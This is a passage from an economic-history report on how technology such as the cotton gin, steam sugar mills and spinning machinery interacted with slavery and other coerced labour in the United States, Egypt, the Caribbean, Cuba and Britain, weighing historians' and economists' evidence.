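|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3 | 698 |
| 1800 | 73 | 894 |
| 1810 | 178 | 1,191 |
| 1820 | 335 | 1,538 |
| 1830 | 732 | 2,009 |
| 1840 | 1,348 | 2,487 |
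| 1850 | 2,136 | 3,204 |
| 1860 | 3,841 | 3,954 |

On these figures, output grew a little over fiftyfold between 1800 and 1860. Olmstead and Rhode's *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (2010) puts the increase at sixtyfold. The historian Edward Baptist gives a hundredfold increase from about 1805 in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (2016), but his baseline of 20 million pounds is smaller than even the 1800 crop.

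The enslaved population grew by 23 to 33 percent in every decade, and growth did not speed up as cotton spread. It grew by 28 percent in the 1790s, when upland cotton was only beginning to matter, which makes it hard to argue that southern slavery was dying out before the gin. South Carolina reopened the African slave trade at the end of 1803, and traders brought in about 40,000 people before a federal ban on the trade took effect in 1808. After that, nearly all the growth came from births exceeding deaths.

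The demand for labor raised the price of enslaved people and led to their forced migration. The real price of a young enslaved man rose by 1.9 percent a year from 1804 and had almost tripled by 1860. Baptist estimates that slaveholders and traders forced a million people to move to the new cotton lands in the South and West. Charles Ball, one of those forced to move, had hoped to buy his freedom in Maryland, but in 1805 a slave trader marched him 500 miles in iron chains to a cotton plantation in South Carolina.

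In the early 1810s, more than 95 percent of American cotton still came from the old Atlantic states. Their share fell to less than half by 1833 and less than a quarter by 1859. Slave owners in Virginia and Maryland could profit from the boom without growing cotton, by selling enslaved people to cotton growers. Ball and other forced migrants said that overseers on the cotton frontier were much more violent than those they had known. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts more violence when a market moves slaves to more productive employers.

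### The gin and the other causes

British inventors had mechanized spinning before Whitney built his gin, and the mills' demand for cotton grew every year. Without that demand, cleaning cotton cheaply would have been worth little. The demand also gave inventors a reason to improve the gin. Joseph Eve had already introduced a self-feeding roller gin in 1788 that ran on animal, wind or water power, although it was expensive and unreliable. The United States gained new cotton land through conquest and purchase, acquiring territory from European powers and driving out Native American nations.

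AI Impacts found that American cotton output was already rising quickly before 1793 and continued on a similar path afterward. This is evidence against a sudden break in the trend, but the data begin only three years before the gin, when output was so small that it could easily grow fast. Early growth also relied partly on Sea Island cotton, which planters repeatedly failed to grow far from the coast. Without a better way to clean upland cotton, the expansion might have slowed once they ran out of suitable coastal land.

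Planters in the lower Mississippi Valley, however, grew Creole cotton, an inland variety with smooth seeds that roller gins could clean. Some upland plants also had smooth seeds, but in one test fiber made up only 28 percent of the weight of their seed cotton, compared with 40 percent for plants with fuzzy seeds. A cotton industry could therefore have developed inland without Whitney's gin, though probably with lower profits. A blight known as the rot was a further obstacle, doing great damage to Creole cotton in the early nineteenth century.

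No study seems to isolate the gin's effect on how many people were enslaved or how long slavery survived, and it is hard to see how one could. The gin spread within a few years, while British demand was rising and settlers were taking new land. Comparing counties suited to upland cotton with other counties would combine all these effects, because each raised the value of labor in the same places. The safest conclusion is that the gin was one of several things that together made inland cotton very profitable, and that cotton profits strengthened slavery.

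Those profits also had political consequences. Baptist estimates that enslaved people made up almost a fifth of the nation's measured wealth in nearly every year. Lenders accepted them as collateral, so merchants and banks far from the cotton fields also had money at stake in the laws that kept people enslaved.

### Why picking became faster

The amount of cotton a person picked in a day quadrupled, although the gin did not make picking faster. In the 704,800 daily records that Olmstead and Rhode collected for 6,200 enslaved people on 142 plantations, average picking on upland plantations rose from 28 pounds in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862. Fiber also made up more of the weight by the 1850s, closer to 30 percent, so picking 100 pounds of fiber took only about three days, compared with 14 at the start of the century. That saved eleven days, about three times as much labor as the improved gin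 saved over the foot gin. Planters nevertheless kept paying more for enslaved pickers.

Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to better seed. In 1806 Walter Burling brought cotton seed from Mexico City to Natchez, Mississippi, and local planters crossed the plants with their own varieties. The new cotton had large bolls that opened wide, which made the fiber easier to grasp. Petit Gulf, one of the hybrids, was popular across the South by the 1830s.

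Olmstead and Rhode also tested other explanations for the rise in picking rates. Larger crews picked more per person, but this effect disappeared when they compared each plantation only with itself over time. Better land helped, since by 1862 pickers in the newer states gathered about 50 percent more than those in the old Atlantic states. But picking rates in the old states also more than doubled after 1811. Better management should also have raised picking rates on Sea Island plantations, where the plants had not become easier to pick, but rates there hardly changed.

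Baptist argues that planters achieved the increase mainly through violence. Drawing on the accounts of formerly enslaved people, he describes a system in which overseers set each picker a minimum weight, whipped those who fell short, and raised the minimum for anyone who exceeded it. In *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015), he accepts that seed was probably part of the reason but calls torture the ultimate cause.

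He also objects to the Sea Island comparison. Enslaved people on the coast could usually stop work once they had finished a fixed task, and their communities had long resisted attempts to increase it. Inland, people had to pick until dark. The steady rates on the coast might therefore reflect a different labor system rather than unchanged plants. This objection greatly weakens the test.

Two smaller comparisons are harder for Baptist to explain. On the Stirling plantation in Louisiana, workers picked a new cotton variety called Mastodon on four days in 1847 and other cotton on the remaining 82. The same people picked 32 percent more on the Mastodon days, after adjusting for the time of year. On the nearby Oakland plantation, 20 freed men and women averaged 157 pounds over two days in October 1866. Enslaved workers there had averaged 74 pounds in October in the 1810s, before Mexican cotton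 arrived. These few days on two plantations don't settle the question, but they show that different plants could make a large difference and that people could pick quickly after slavery ended.

Baptist points out that picking rates seem to have stopped rising after emancipation and may have fallen. Olmstead and Rhode also found declines on other plantations late in the war and just after it, which suggests that force had kept effort high. Baptist adds that the British took American seed, gins and planters to India but could not compete without slavery. However, breeders had developed the American varieties for the soils and climate of the Mississippi Valley, and that alone could have made them do badly in India.

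Everyone in this dispute accepts that planters used violence, and Olmstead and Rhode quote planters who whipped people for light picking or threatened to. But for violence to explain most of the increase in picking rates, it would have had to make people several times faster at picking the same plants. A quota that rises whenever a worker exceeds it also gives the worker a reason not to exceed it. Better seed therefore explains most of the increase more convincingly, while force helps to explain why people picked as hard as they did throughout the period.

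Better seed may also have encouraged more violence. The new plants made an hour of hard picking worth far more, which gave owners more reason to force people to work hard. Coercion was fairly easy to organize, because overseers could weigh each person's cotton at the end of the day and punish anyone who had picked too little. Printed account books for recording the picking had appeared by the 1810s, and the most popular one came out in 1847.

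### Egypt and the American Civil War

When the Civil War cut off most American cotton between 1861 and 1865, prices soared and growers elsewhere increased production. Egypt's output had quadrupled by 1865. In *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, Saleh (2024) used this boom to study how a sudden rise in the price of cotton affects labor coercion. The study tests the effect of a price shock rather than of a machine, but it isolates the effect of demand better than American history does, because the boom originated abroad and Egypt produced too little cotton to set the world price.

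Egyptian landholders had two ways to coerce workers. Anyone with enough money could buy slaves, whom traders brought mostly from Sudan. The owners of the largest estates, who belonged to the Ottoman-Egyptian elite, could also use the state's soldiers to make local peasants work for them. Before the boom, few Egyptians used slaves in farming, and most slaves in the cities were women, presumably domestic servants.

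Saleh drew samples of about 80,000 people each from the censuses of 1848 and 1868. He compared 25 rural districts that appear in both, with 2,469 households in the first year and 3,321 in the second. The basic method was to see whether slavery grew more in districts where cotton grew well:

outcome = δ × (cotton yield × 1868) + district effect + year effect + controls.

The district effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The coefficient δ then measures how much more the outcome changed for each additional unit of cotton yield. The controls include grain yields and distance from Suez, because a grain boom in the 1850s and forced labor on the Suez Canal could also have affected these districts.

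The enslaved population of rural Egypt rose from about 40,000 in 1848 to 145,000 in 1868. The number of slaves per household rose by 0.19 more in districts with high cotton yields than in districts with low yields, a difference about four times the 1848 average. Most of the new slaves in cotton districts were males of working age, so they probably did farm work, although the census did not record their tasks.

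Village headmen, who held medium-sized farms, bought most of the slaves. Their households gained about three more slaves each in high-yield districts than elsewhere. The elite had less need to buy slaves because it could take local workers by force. Large estates in high-yield districts gained about 61 more local people each than those in low-yield districts, and also added soldiers and guards. The share of household heads who worked for wages on farms fell by 13 percentage points more in the high-yield districts.

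Saleh argues that the two forms of coercion reinforced each other. When the elite seized local workers, headmen had fewer people to hire and bought slaves instead. His evidence is that headmen in cotton districts bought more slaves where state coercion was already more common in 1848.

The evidence on slavery is stronger than the evidence on state coercion, which comes from only 29 large estates across both years. A stricter statistical test could not distinguish the increase of 61 people from chance. The share of the rural population living on large estates also fell, from 7 to 3 percent, so the remaining estates were fewer but larger. Saleh had only one census from before the boom, so he could not directly check whether slavery was already growing faster in the cotton districts. He measured cotton yields in 1877, after the boom, but got similar results with other measures of how well the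 land suited cotton.

The effect of higher demand for slaves depended on whether buyers could import them. Egyptian buyers could, so the number of slaves there rose. In the United States, where importing slaves was illegal after 1808, higher demand raised their price and moved them to the cotton frontier. Unlike a price boom, the gin lowered costs for every grower, so competition eventually passed some of the gain on to textile makers and their customers. The gin also took over work that people had done before.

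Egypt abolished slavery in 1877 under British pressure. Wages then rose more where slavery had been more common, although the wage data cover only a few provinces. Saleh found no clear change in the elite's use of forced local labor. The headmen, who could no longer buy slaves, now had to compete with the elite for workers. Headmen who represented cotton districts in parliament began to speak at greater length against state coercion, and Saleh suggests that their opposition may have kept the elite from taking even more workers by force.

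## Steam-powered sugar mills in the Caribbean

In 1789 the brewer Samuel Whitbread wrote to the engine makers Boulton & Watt to ask whether a machine could take over slaves' work in the West Indies. He was writing on behalf of William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade. Tann (1997), in *Steam and Sugar*, reports that the firm had already advised one planter against steam. In 1790 Whitbread proposed a subscription scheme, hoping that engines might help bring about abolition. One intended subscriber, Lord Penrhyn, owned plantations in Jamaica and opposed abolition in Parliament, so he was probably more interested in cheaper sugar.

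A sugar mill squeezed the juice out of cane between heavy rollers, which animals, wind or water usually turned. According to Tann, an animal-powered mill needed about five slaves and an efficient steam mill three. On a plantation with 200 slaves, the engine would have saved the labor of 1 percent of the workforce. Most of the others prepared the ground, planted, weeded and cut cane by hand. Crowley's *Sugar Machines* (2016) found that European artists drew the mill repeatedly but gave field workers only token attention. People in London who knew plantations from these engravings could easily have overestimated how much of the work the mill did.

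Steam could even increase the need for slaves. Cane starts to lose its sugar as soon as it is cut, so a planter could grow only as much as the mill could crush during the harvest. A more powerful mill raised that limit and made cane cutting more valuable, as the gin did for cotton picking.

Planters bought steam engines, and the Caribbean became by far the largest overseas market for British ones. But Britain ended slavery in its colonies through an act of Parliament that took full effect in 1838. Cuba, a Spanish colony, kept slavery until 1886 and built the most advanced sugar mills in the region, so it provides a much longer test of whether steam-powered mills and slavery could coexist.

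### The Cuban mill

Cuba was a minor sugar producer until the 1790s, when a slave revolution destroyed the industry in neighboring Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. *'Rich flames and hired tears'* (Curry-Machado, 2009) describes how Cuban planters then looked abroad for machinery. One bought a steam engine in London in 1796 but had little success. Another, Pedro Diago, ground a whole harvest by steam in 1819. Steam drove 20 percent of Cuban mills in 1846 and 70 percent in 1860. Average output per mill rose from 72 tons a year in 1830 to 316 tons in 1860, and the largest mills made 3,000 tons.

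Planters also mechanized the steps after grinding. On older estates, slaves boiled down the juice in a row of open kettles. Vacuum pans boiled it at lower pressure and temperature, which made better sugar. Centrifuges, which a Cuban mill first used in 1849, spun the molasses out of the crystals. Bergad (1989), in *The Economic Viability of Sugar Production Based on Slave Labor in Cuba*, finds that the most modern mills had both machines by the 1860s and 1870s. By then, railways had opened new land in the interior, and planters were laying track inside their estates to get cane to the mill faster.

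Although the British consul in Havana reported in 1873 that planters had done everything, "at vast cost, to supersede or supplement manual labour", none of their machines cut cane.

Planters hired engineers from Britain, the United States and other industrial countries to run the engines, and 622 of them settled in Cuba between 1843 and 1852. Slaves did most of the field work and much of the heavy work in the mill. From 1847 planters also imported more than 100,000 Chinese men on eight-year contracts, and employers considered them especially suited to work with machinery. Scott (1984), in *Explaining Abolition*, doubts that these men were really free workers, because employers used much the same force on them as on slaves. By this report's definition they were bonded laborers.

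Some slaves worked with the engines too. On the Palma estate, 11 of the 75 adult male slaves had a trade, and two of them did engineering work. Henry Elkins, a hired engineer, used to leave an enslaved man, Juan Lucumí, in charge of his engine when he was away. Another planter valued an enslaved engineer and blacksmith at $5,000, which Curry-Machado puts at twenty times the average price of a male slave. The planter gave the $5,000 figure in a letter to the British consul after troops had killed or arrested ten of his slaves, so he may have exaggerated.

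### The dispute over machinery and slavery

The Cuban historian Manuel Moreno Fraginals argued from the 1960s onward that slavery and advanced machinery were incompatible. He held that a planter who modernized his mill needed wage workers to run it, so slavery was already breaking down from within before Spain abolished it. Ashraf and colleagues make a similar argument that Prussian lords with industrial capital had more use for careful, willing workers than for serfs.

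Juan Lucumí and the men at Palma were exceptions to Moreno's claim that "the slave had no contact with the engine". They were a small elite, and a few cases cannot show how well a mill would have run with slaves in all its skilled jobs. Planters did not need to find out, since they could hire a few engineers and use slaves for the other work.

Scott and Bergad studied the areas with the best machinery. Cuban mills made 720,250 metric tons of sugar in 1868, over two-fifths of all the cane sugar sold on the world market, and slaves still did much of the work. Nearly all the great mills were in the province of Matanzas. Scott's *Slave Emancipation in Cuba* (1985) emphasizes that slavery lasted in the main sugar areas well after Spain began gradual abolition in 1870. If machines had undermined slavery, it should have broken down in those areas first.

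Bergad used tax and census records to study plantation income in Matanzas. In the district of Colón, annual income per worker rose 17 percent, from 309.6 pesos in 1865 to 361.6 in 1876. In four parts of the district, the number of mills grew from 73 to 106 over the same years. Planters were still investing in slave plantations after abolition had begun.

In the accounts Bergad found, a free worker cost 25 pesos a month. A hired slave also cost about 25, with 17 pesos going to the owner as rent and about 8 to upkeep. Planters apparently expected about the same work from both. The rent also shows what slavery was still worth to an owner, since it went to him rather than to the person doing the work. Planters would not have paid that much rent if modern mills had made slaves nearly useless.

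Bergad's records give the income of a whole plantation, without separating field from mill or slaves from Chinese and free workers, so income per worker could have risen because of better machines even if slaves never worked with them. The records also lack the costs needed to calculate a rate of return. Juan Poey, who owned a large mill called Las Cañas, calculated in the early 1860s that an average plantation lost about 4 percent a year on its capital, but he was trying to persuade Spain to cut taxes on sugar.

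Poey's politics are better evidence than his accounts. Moreno himself called Poey's mill, Las Cañas, the most modern in Cuba. Yet Poey was campaigning for permission to import supposedly free African laborers, which suggests he wanted more cheap workers under his control. Francisco Feliciano Ibáñez, another large planter, promoted big central mills while taking a conservative position on abolition. Planters like these saw machinery and coerced labor as compatible.

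By the 1870s, many estates had a mixture of owned slaves, rented slaves, Chinese contract workers and free laborers. Moreno considered this a sign that slavery was disintegrating, as were planters' efforts to treat slaves better so that they would have more children. Scott replies that concessions such as bonuses and garden plots could also strengthen slavery, depending on the circumstances. The profits and prices fit her interpretation better. Planters looked for other workers because they were short of slaves, but they kept using the slaves they had.

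### War, politics and the end of the slave trade

The shortage came mainly from the end of the slave trade. Spain had outlawed the trade by 1821, but smugglers kept landing captives into the 1860s. In 1848 a British consul put the death rate among Cuban slaves at 5 percent a year. At that rate, a plantation without births or new purchases would lose half its slaves in 14 years. Once the smuggling stopped, planters could maintain their workforce only by raising more children in slavery or finding other workers.

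In 1868, Cubans in the east of the island rebelled against Spain. Slaves joined the fighting, and in 1870 Spain passed a law freeing the newborn children of slaves and slaves over 60. The peace of 1878 freed slaves who had fought for the rebels. The following year, people still enslaved in the east rebelled or refused to work. Spain responded by sending more troops and, in 1880, passing an abolition law that kept former slaves working for their old owners under a form of apprenticeship. Spain ended this system in 1886, two years early.

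Scott credits much of the speed of this process to slaves who fled, rebelled, filed lawsuits and bought their freedom. Between 1873 and 1877, officials recorded 3,359 agreements that let a slave buy freedom at a fixed price in installments. The city of Havana accounted for 1,413 of them, probably because slaves in a city had more chances to earn money.

The war also makes the regions harder to compare. The east had the smaller, older mills and most of the fighting, while a British vice-consul wrote in 1880 that the country around Matanzas had suffered little. Slavery may have lasted longer in Matanzas because of the profits from its machinery or because the war hardly reached it. Slavery was strongest where the machinery was best, which counts against Moreno's claim that machinery itself destroyed slavery. But the comparison cannot rule out that machinery weakened slavery somewhat and that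 the war concealed this effect.

Cuban sugar production underwent its largest reorganization as slavery was ending and afterward. Huge central mills concentrated on processing and bought cane from separate growers, called colonos, whose families and hired workers cut it. In the Remedios region, according to *Social and Economic Aspects of Sugar Production in Cuba, 1880–1930*, the number of mills fell from 40 in 1878 to 17 in 1894 while output more than doubled. The end of slavery may have encouraged planters to separate growing from milling, although foreign competition was also pushing them toward larger mills.

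### Falling sugar prices in the British colonies

Spain abolished slavery while Cuban sugar was still profitable. In the British colonies, profits disappeared after abolition, partly because European beet sugar and new cane growers drove down the price. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, used this sequence to study how planters' power affected free workers. They followed 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913, while the price of sugar fell by three-quarters.

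At emancipation in August 1838, former slaves left the plantations in large numbers and wages jumped. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their earlier level, because planters had learned to use the law to make it harder to earn a living elsewhere. Carvalho and Dippel, in related work on these colonies, note that abolitionists in London were watching how planters treated workers on the plantations. Planters therefore had good reason to limit workers' alternatives to plantation work instead.

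Most workers lived in cottages on plantation land and grew food nearby. If they left mid-season or refused to work harvest hours, which could reach 90 a week, the planter could evict them and destroy their crops. Colonial governments kept public land off the market or sold it only in large lots, and they taxed small farms heavily. Magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, jailed people for farming on abandoned estates. Some colonies also paid to bring in indentured workers from India. Guyana received a net total of 230,000, and Dippel and colleagues estimate that this lowered wages there by about a fifth.

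In their model, the planter and the worker bargain over the value of the sugar they produce together. The wage is

w = (1 − θ)·S + θ·(F − C).

S is the value of the sugar, and θ is the planter's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. F is what the worker could earn on a small farm if nobody interfered, and C is how much coercion reduces those earnings. If θ is one half, S is 100, F is 60 and C is 20, the wage is 70. If sugar prices fall and S drops to 80, the wage falls to 60. But if the planters also lose the power to coerce and C drops to zero, the wage returns to 70.

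To measure planters' power, Dippel and colleagues used sugar's share of each colony's exports, because planters dominated sugar while small farmers grew many of the crops that replaced it. They took wages and imprisonment rates from the colonies' annual reports to London and estimated

log wage = β × sugar share + γ × log sugar price + colony effect.

The colony effect accounts for lasting differences between colonies. The estimates from 944 yearly wage figures are β = −0.44 and γ = 0.19, so wages were lower when planters were strong and higher when sugar was expensive. The table applies these estimates to the whole period and gives wage changes in log points, where −0.24 means a fall of about 21 percent and 0.20 a rise of about 22 percent.

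| What happened to sugar | Effect of cheaper sugar on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Combined effect on wages | Change in imprisonment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed dominant | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0% |
| Lost about half its export share | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0.00 | −29% |
| Disappeared | −0.24 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −54% |

Sugar might have declined in some colonies because workers there had found better alternatives. In that case, higher wages would have weakened the planters, rather than the planters' weakness raising wages. Dippel and colleagues therefore looked for causes of sugar's decline outside the labor market. One was hurricane damage. The other was how much of a colony's land suited sugarcane, which an expert calculated for them from climate, slope and soil. Suitability mattered because planters gave up poor land first when the price of sugar fell.

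Hurricanes had lasting effects because they destroyed mills, which were expensive to replace and which every plantation needed on the estate or close by. After storms in 1848 and 1852 wrecked the sugar industry in the Virgin Islands, sugar prices were too low to justify rebuilding. Many planters abandoned their land, and former slaves raised livestock on small plots. Within 20 years, wages there had almost tripled relative to those in Barbados. The estimate of β was −0.50, close to the original estimate, when it was based only on the changes in sugar's share predicted by land and hurricanes.

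This method would work best if land and hurricanes affected wages only through planters' power, which is doubtful. When planters abandoned estates, they left land that workers could farm, which would have improved workers' alternatives even if the courts had not changed. In Jamaica, the number of small freehold farms rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 111,957 in 1890. On St Vincent, 70 percent of the land was public and unused at emancipation, while plantations owned more than 95 percent of Barbados. The higher wages may therefore partly reflect free land of the kind Domar described, not only a decline in coercion.

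In *Labour coercion and outside options*, a VoxEU summary of a later draft, Dippel and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the effect on wages to reduced coercion, which they measure by imprisonment and by court cases over trespassing and squatting. But people who can get land legally have less reason to trespass, so these numbers could fall even if the law stayed just as harsh. The estimated wage effect is also much larger in the later draft, where halving the plantations' power raised wages by 60 percent. In the earlier draft, halving sugar's share of exports raised them by about 25 percent.

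Comparisons within colonies support the same conclusion. Dippel and colleagues compared parishes in the same colony and year in Grenada, Jamaica and Nevis, controlling for lasting differences between parishes. Where sugar took up 10 percentage points more of the cultivated land, about six more people per thousand died each year. Events that drew workers away from a whole colony, such as a gold rush or canal project abroad, could not explain this difference, but the amount of spare land in each parish might.

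Cheaper sugar alone did not reduce coercion. After accounting for sugar's share of exports, Dippel and colleagues found no clear relationship between the price of sugar and imprisonment. In Barbados, the price fell by a third in the 30 years after emancipation, but sugar still made up about 85 percent of exports and the imprisonment rate rose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts less coercion when a worker's output loses value, but it does not account for politics. Planters in Barbados still owned nearly all the land and dominated the legislature, the courts and the police.

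## Factory machinery and penal labor contracts in industrial Britain

Magistrates in Barbados jailed legally free workers after 1838. Workers in Britain were also legally free, but a miner or mill hand who quit before the end of a contract could go to prison. Parliament kept this penalty until 1875, when Britain had been the world's leading industrial country for decades. British employers combined advanced machinery with the coerced labor of pauper children whom parish officials bound to the mills and adults whom the courts could punish for leaving.

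### Pauper children in the spinning mills

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) put the time at 2,000 hours for the first spinning mule, a 1780 machine that spun many threads at once, and 300 hours for the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Richard Arkwright's water frame, the other main spinning machine, replaced the spinner's skill almost entirely. Workers mostly joined broken threads and changed full bobbins, and children could do both.

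Early mills ran on water power, so owners built them beside fast rivers, often where few people lived. Samuel Greg opened Quarry Bank Mill in Styal, Cheshire, in 1784. Three years later, Styal had only 420 inhabitants. According to *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025), Greg brought in children from parish workhouses around the country. He housed, clothed and fed these parish apprentices but paid them no wages.

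Parishes had to support their own poor, and since the sixteenth century they had apprenticed poor children to masters who would keep and train them. Levene (2010), in *Parish apprenticeship and the old poor law in London*, studied 3,285 children whom London parishes bound between 1767 and 1833, at an average age of 12. Cotton was the largest single employer, with 467 children, though most went to other trades, many of them in small workshops. Cotton mills put the existing apprenticeship system to a new use by taking children in large groups. The parish of St Clement Danes sent 290 of its 630 apprentices into cotton.

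Officials saved money by sending a child away, and parents who objected could lose their poor relief. Masters got workers for years at a time, could demand long hours, and had no parents nearby to interfere. Magistrates could punish apprentices who ran away, so the apprenticeship was bonded labor, although many officials also saw it as training. Honeyman, who wrote the first detailed study of factory apprenticeship, doubts that all early mill masters were harsh or that parishes were always eager to get rid of their children.

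Mills preferred children partly because the machines made them useful. Galbi (1994) argues in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* that mills also preferred them because adults new to factory work were not very productive. As the industry grew, so did the supply of experienced adults, and mills relied less on children. In 1788 children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered equipment in 143 water mills. By 1835 only 43 percent of cotton mill workers were under 18.

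*Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (Humphries 2010) uses working men's autobiographies to show that child labor as a whole increased between 1790 and 1850, partly because of mechanization and partly because many families were large or had lost a father. In a VoxEU summary of her work on 617 of these memoirs, Humphries reports that most children worked mainly to help their mothers and siblings. Employers were more likely to use violence on pauper apprentices, because these children were unpaid and could not be dismissed, which left few other ways to motivate them. The memoirs leave out women and anyone who died young or never learned to write, so they may understate the worst treatment.

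Several changes ended parish apprenticeship in the mills. Steam engines allowed owners to build in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. In 1816 Parliament limited how far London parishes could send children and barred them from apprenticing any child under nine, although some parishes ignored the rules. According to You and Tertzakian, legislation made apprentices increasingly expensive, and few factories used them after 1833. At Quarry Bank, many former apprentices stayed on and married, and the Gregs hired their children for wages. The mill took its last workhouse apprentices in 1847.

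Better machinery did not end the demand for children's work. In 1851 Quarry Bank employed 36 children aged 8 to 12 among 406 workers. They wound yarn, helped at the mules and tended the machines that combed the raw cotton. None worked in the rooms with the water frame's improved successor, which broke fewer threads. At the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, children under 13 made up 18 percent of the workforce in 1838, 22 percent in 1841 and 12 percent in 1844. Both firms were unusually large and could more easily afford the schooling the law required for young workers, so smaller mills may have used fewer children. But the records show that employers could stop using bound children while still wanting cheap child labor.

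### Handloom weavers and factory discipline

Spinning machines at first made weavers better off. Cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for weaving, which people still did at home on handlooms. The same boom made cotton picking more valuable in the American South, but slaveholders took the gain there, while British weavers, who were free, kept much of what they gained. Some accounts say that between about 1780 and 1800 a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

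Weavers' pay then collapsed. The table shows Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the cotton industry in old pence (12 to the shilling).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 | 124 |
| Average weekly pay for both groups | 200 | 108 |

Adjusted for prices, handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half and factory workers' pay by about a tenth. These figures are approximate, because weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied. Some of the evidence comes from inquiries Parliament held after weavers petitioned for help, so the weavers had a reason to stress their hardship. But witnesses who had no sympathy for them also described a steep fall in their pay.

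The timing suggests that the power loom, which wove cloth in factories, was only part of the reason handloom weavers' pay fell, although Acemoglu and Johnson blame it. Pay had already been falling for years by 1813, when Britain had just 2,400 power looms, compared with 14,150 in 1820. In the first decade of the century, power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the high wages of the 1790s had drawn in many more people, and their numbers kept growing while pay fell. The power loom explains much better why wages did not recover in the 1820s, when it became several times faster than a handloom and factories installed it in large numbers. Acemoglu and Johnson also suggest that the weavers' distress helped persuade the economist David Ricardo, who had told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, to reverse his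 position two years later.

Many weavers kept working at home even after factory workers began to earn more. There were too few factory jobs for all of them, and Acemoglu and Johnson, following the historian E. P. Thompson, also emphasize the independence weavers lost by taking one. Weavers at home chose their hours and worked with their families, while factory workers kept hours set by the owner and worked under supervisors. Employers in some districts also agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another local firm.

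Low pay, strict supervision and the fear of dismissal are not coercion in themselves. A weaver earning 99 pence a week could take another job once he had finished the cloth on his loom, if he could find one. Employers who agree not to hire each other's workers make it harder to quit, but they do not use force.

The state used force to weaken workers' bargaining power. Until 1824, magistrates could jail workers who united to demand higher wages, while employers could act together with little risk of punishment. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832. In August 1819, troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who were calling for parliamentary reform, a cause that many weavers supported. These measures help explain why workers gained so little from the new machines, but it was contract law that held workers in their jobs.

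### Prison for leaving work

The Master and Servant Acts made it a crime for a worker to break an employment contract. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, provide the main statistical study of how employers used the acts. In their web appendix, they trace the acts to medieval and Tudor laws that applied most clearly to farm workers. As industry grew, it was unclear which new occupations these laws covered, so Parliament extended the criminal penalties. Under an act of 1823, a magistrate could jail a worker for up to three months with hard labor for leaving early, staying away or misbehaving at work. An employer who broke the same contract, for example by not paying wages, faced only a civil claim.

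Naidu and Yuchtman used official counts of prosecutions in the districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875, when there were about 10,000 a year. They wanted to know whether employers prosecuted more when they needed workers more. Simply comparing prosecutions with local wages or employment would not answer this, because prosecutions could themselves affect both. Instead, they used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which no single district could do much to influence. In simplified form, they estimated

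prosecutions = β × (local presence of the industry × log price of its product) + district effect + year effect.

Saleh used the same basic method for Egypt's cotton districts. A positive β means that when the price of coal rose, for instance, prosecutions rose more in coal districts than elsewhere. For cotton, the measure is the price of cloth relative to that of raw cotton, because mills cut back when raw cotton became expensive, as it did during the American Civil War.

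Prosecutions rose with labor demand in all three industries. In a boom, other employers offered more than the worker's contract paid, so more workers wanted to leave and employers had more to lose if they did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts that better outside options reduce coercion, but it assumes the employer knows what the worker could earn elsewhere when setting the wage. Under the British contracts, the wage was already fixed when the better offers arrived.

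Naidu and Yuchtman also explain why workers might have signed such contracts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers without long contracts pay 26 shillings a week in booms and 16 in slumps, and that each is equally likely. Pay then averages 21 shillings, but a worker who worries about slumps may prefer a steady 20. An employer who offers this loses 4 shillings a week in a slump and gains 6 in a boom if the worker stays. The threat of jail makes the worker more likely to stay, so the employer can afford to offer the steady wage. On this view, the law let workers trade some pay for security. Once they had signed, however, they were bonded, like the indentured migrants to the Americas.

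After repeal, wages rose more in counties that had had more prosecutions, and they responded more strongly to changes in labor demand. Both results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the law had merely stopped workers from taking better offers. The wage data don't measure how much workers valued the security they lost, though the unions' long campaign against the law suggests that many did not think it a good bargain. Repeal also took effect everywhere at once, so wages may have risen more in the heavily prosecuted counties for some other reason, such as stronger unions.

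A later check weakened the evidence on prosecutions. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues' *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (2024) reproduced all the regression tables, but the results held up in only half of its further tests. They were sensitive to a test that allowed each region its own year-to-year changes, and to one that compared breach-of-contract prosecutions with prosecutions for other offenses, in case booms increased prosecutions of every kind. The regional test is very demanding because coal, iron and textiles were concentrated in particular regions, so removing regional changes also removes much of the effect of a boom. The comparison with other offenses is more troubling, since it suggests that part of the increase in prosecutions may have had nothing to do with employers' need for workers.

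Even if the increase is real, employers may not have become quicker to prosecute. More workers break their contracts in a boom, so prosecutions would rise even if employers took the same share of those who did to court. The figures also leave out workers who stayed because they feared jail. But the 10,000 cases a year show that criminal penalties were in regular use in an advanced industrial economy.

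### How workers won repeal

Trade unions began a national campaign against the law in the 1860s, led at first by unions in Glasgow. They objected that only workers faced jail for breaking a contract, and that employers could use the law to prosecute strikers who had broken their contracts by stopping work without notice. In 1867 Parliament made fines the usual penalty but kept prison for serious cases.

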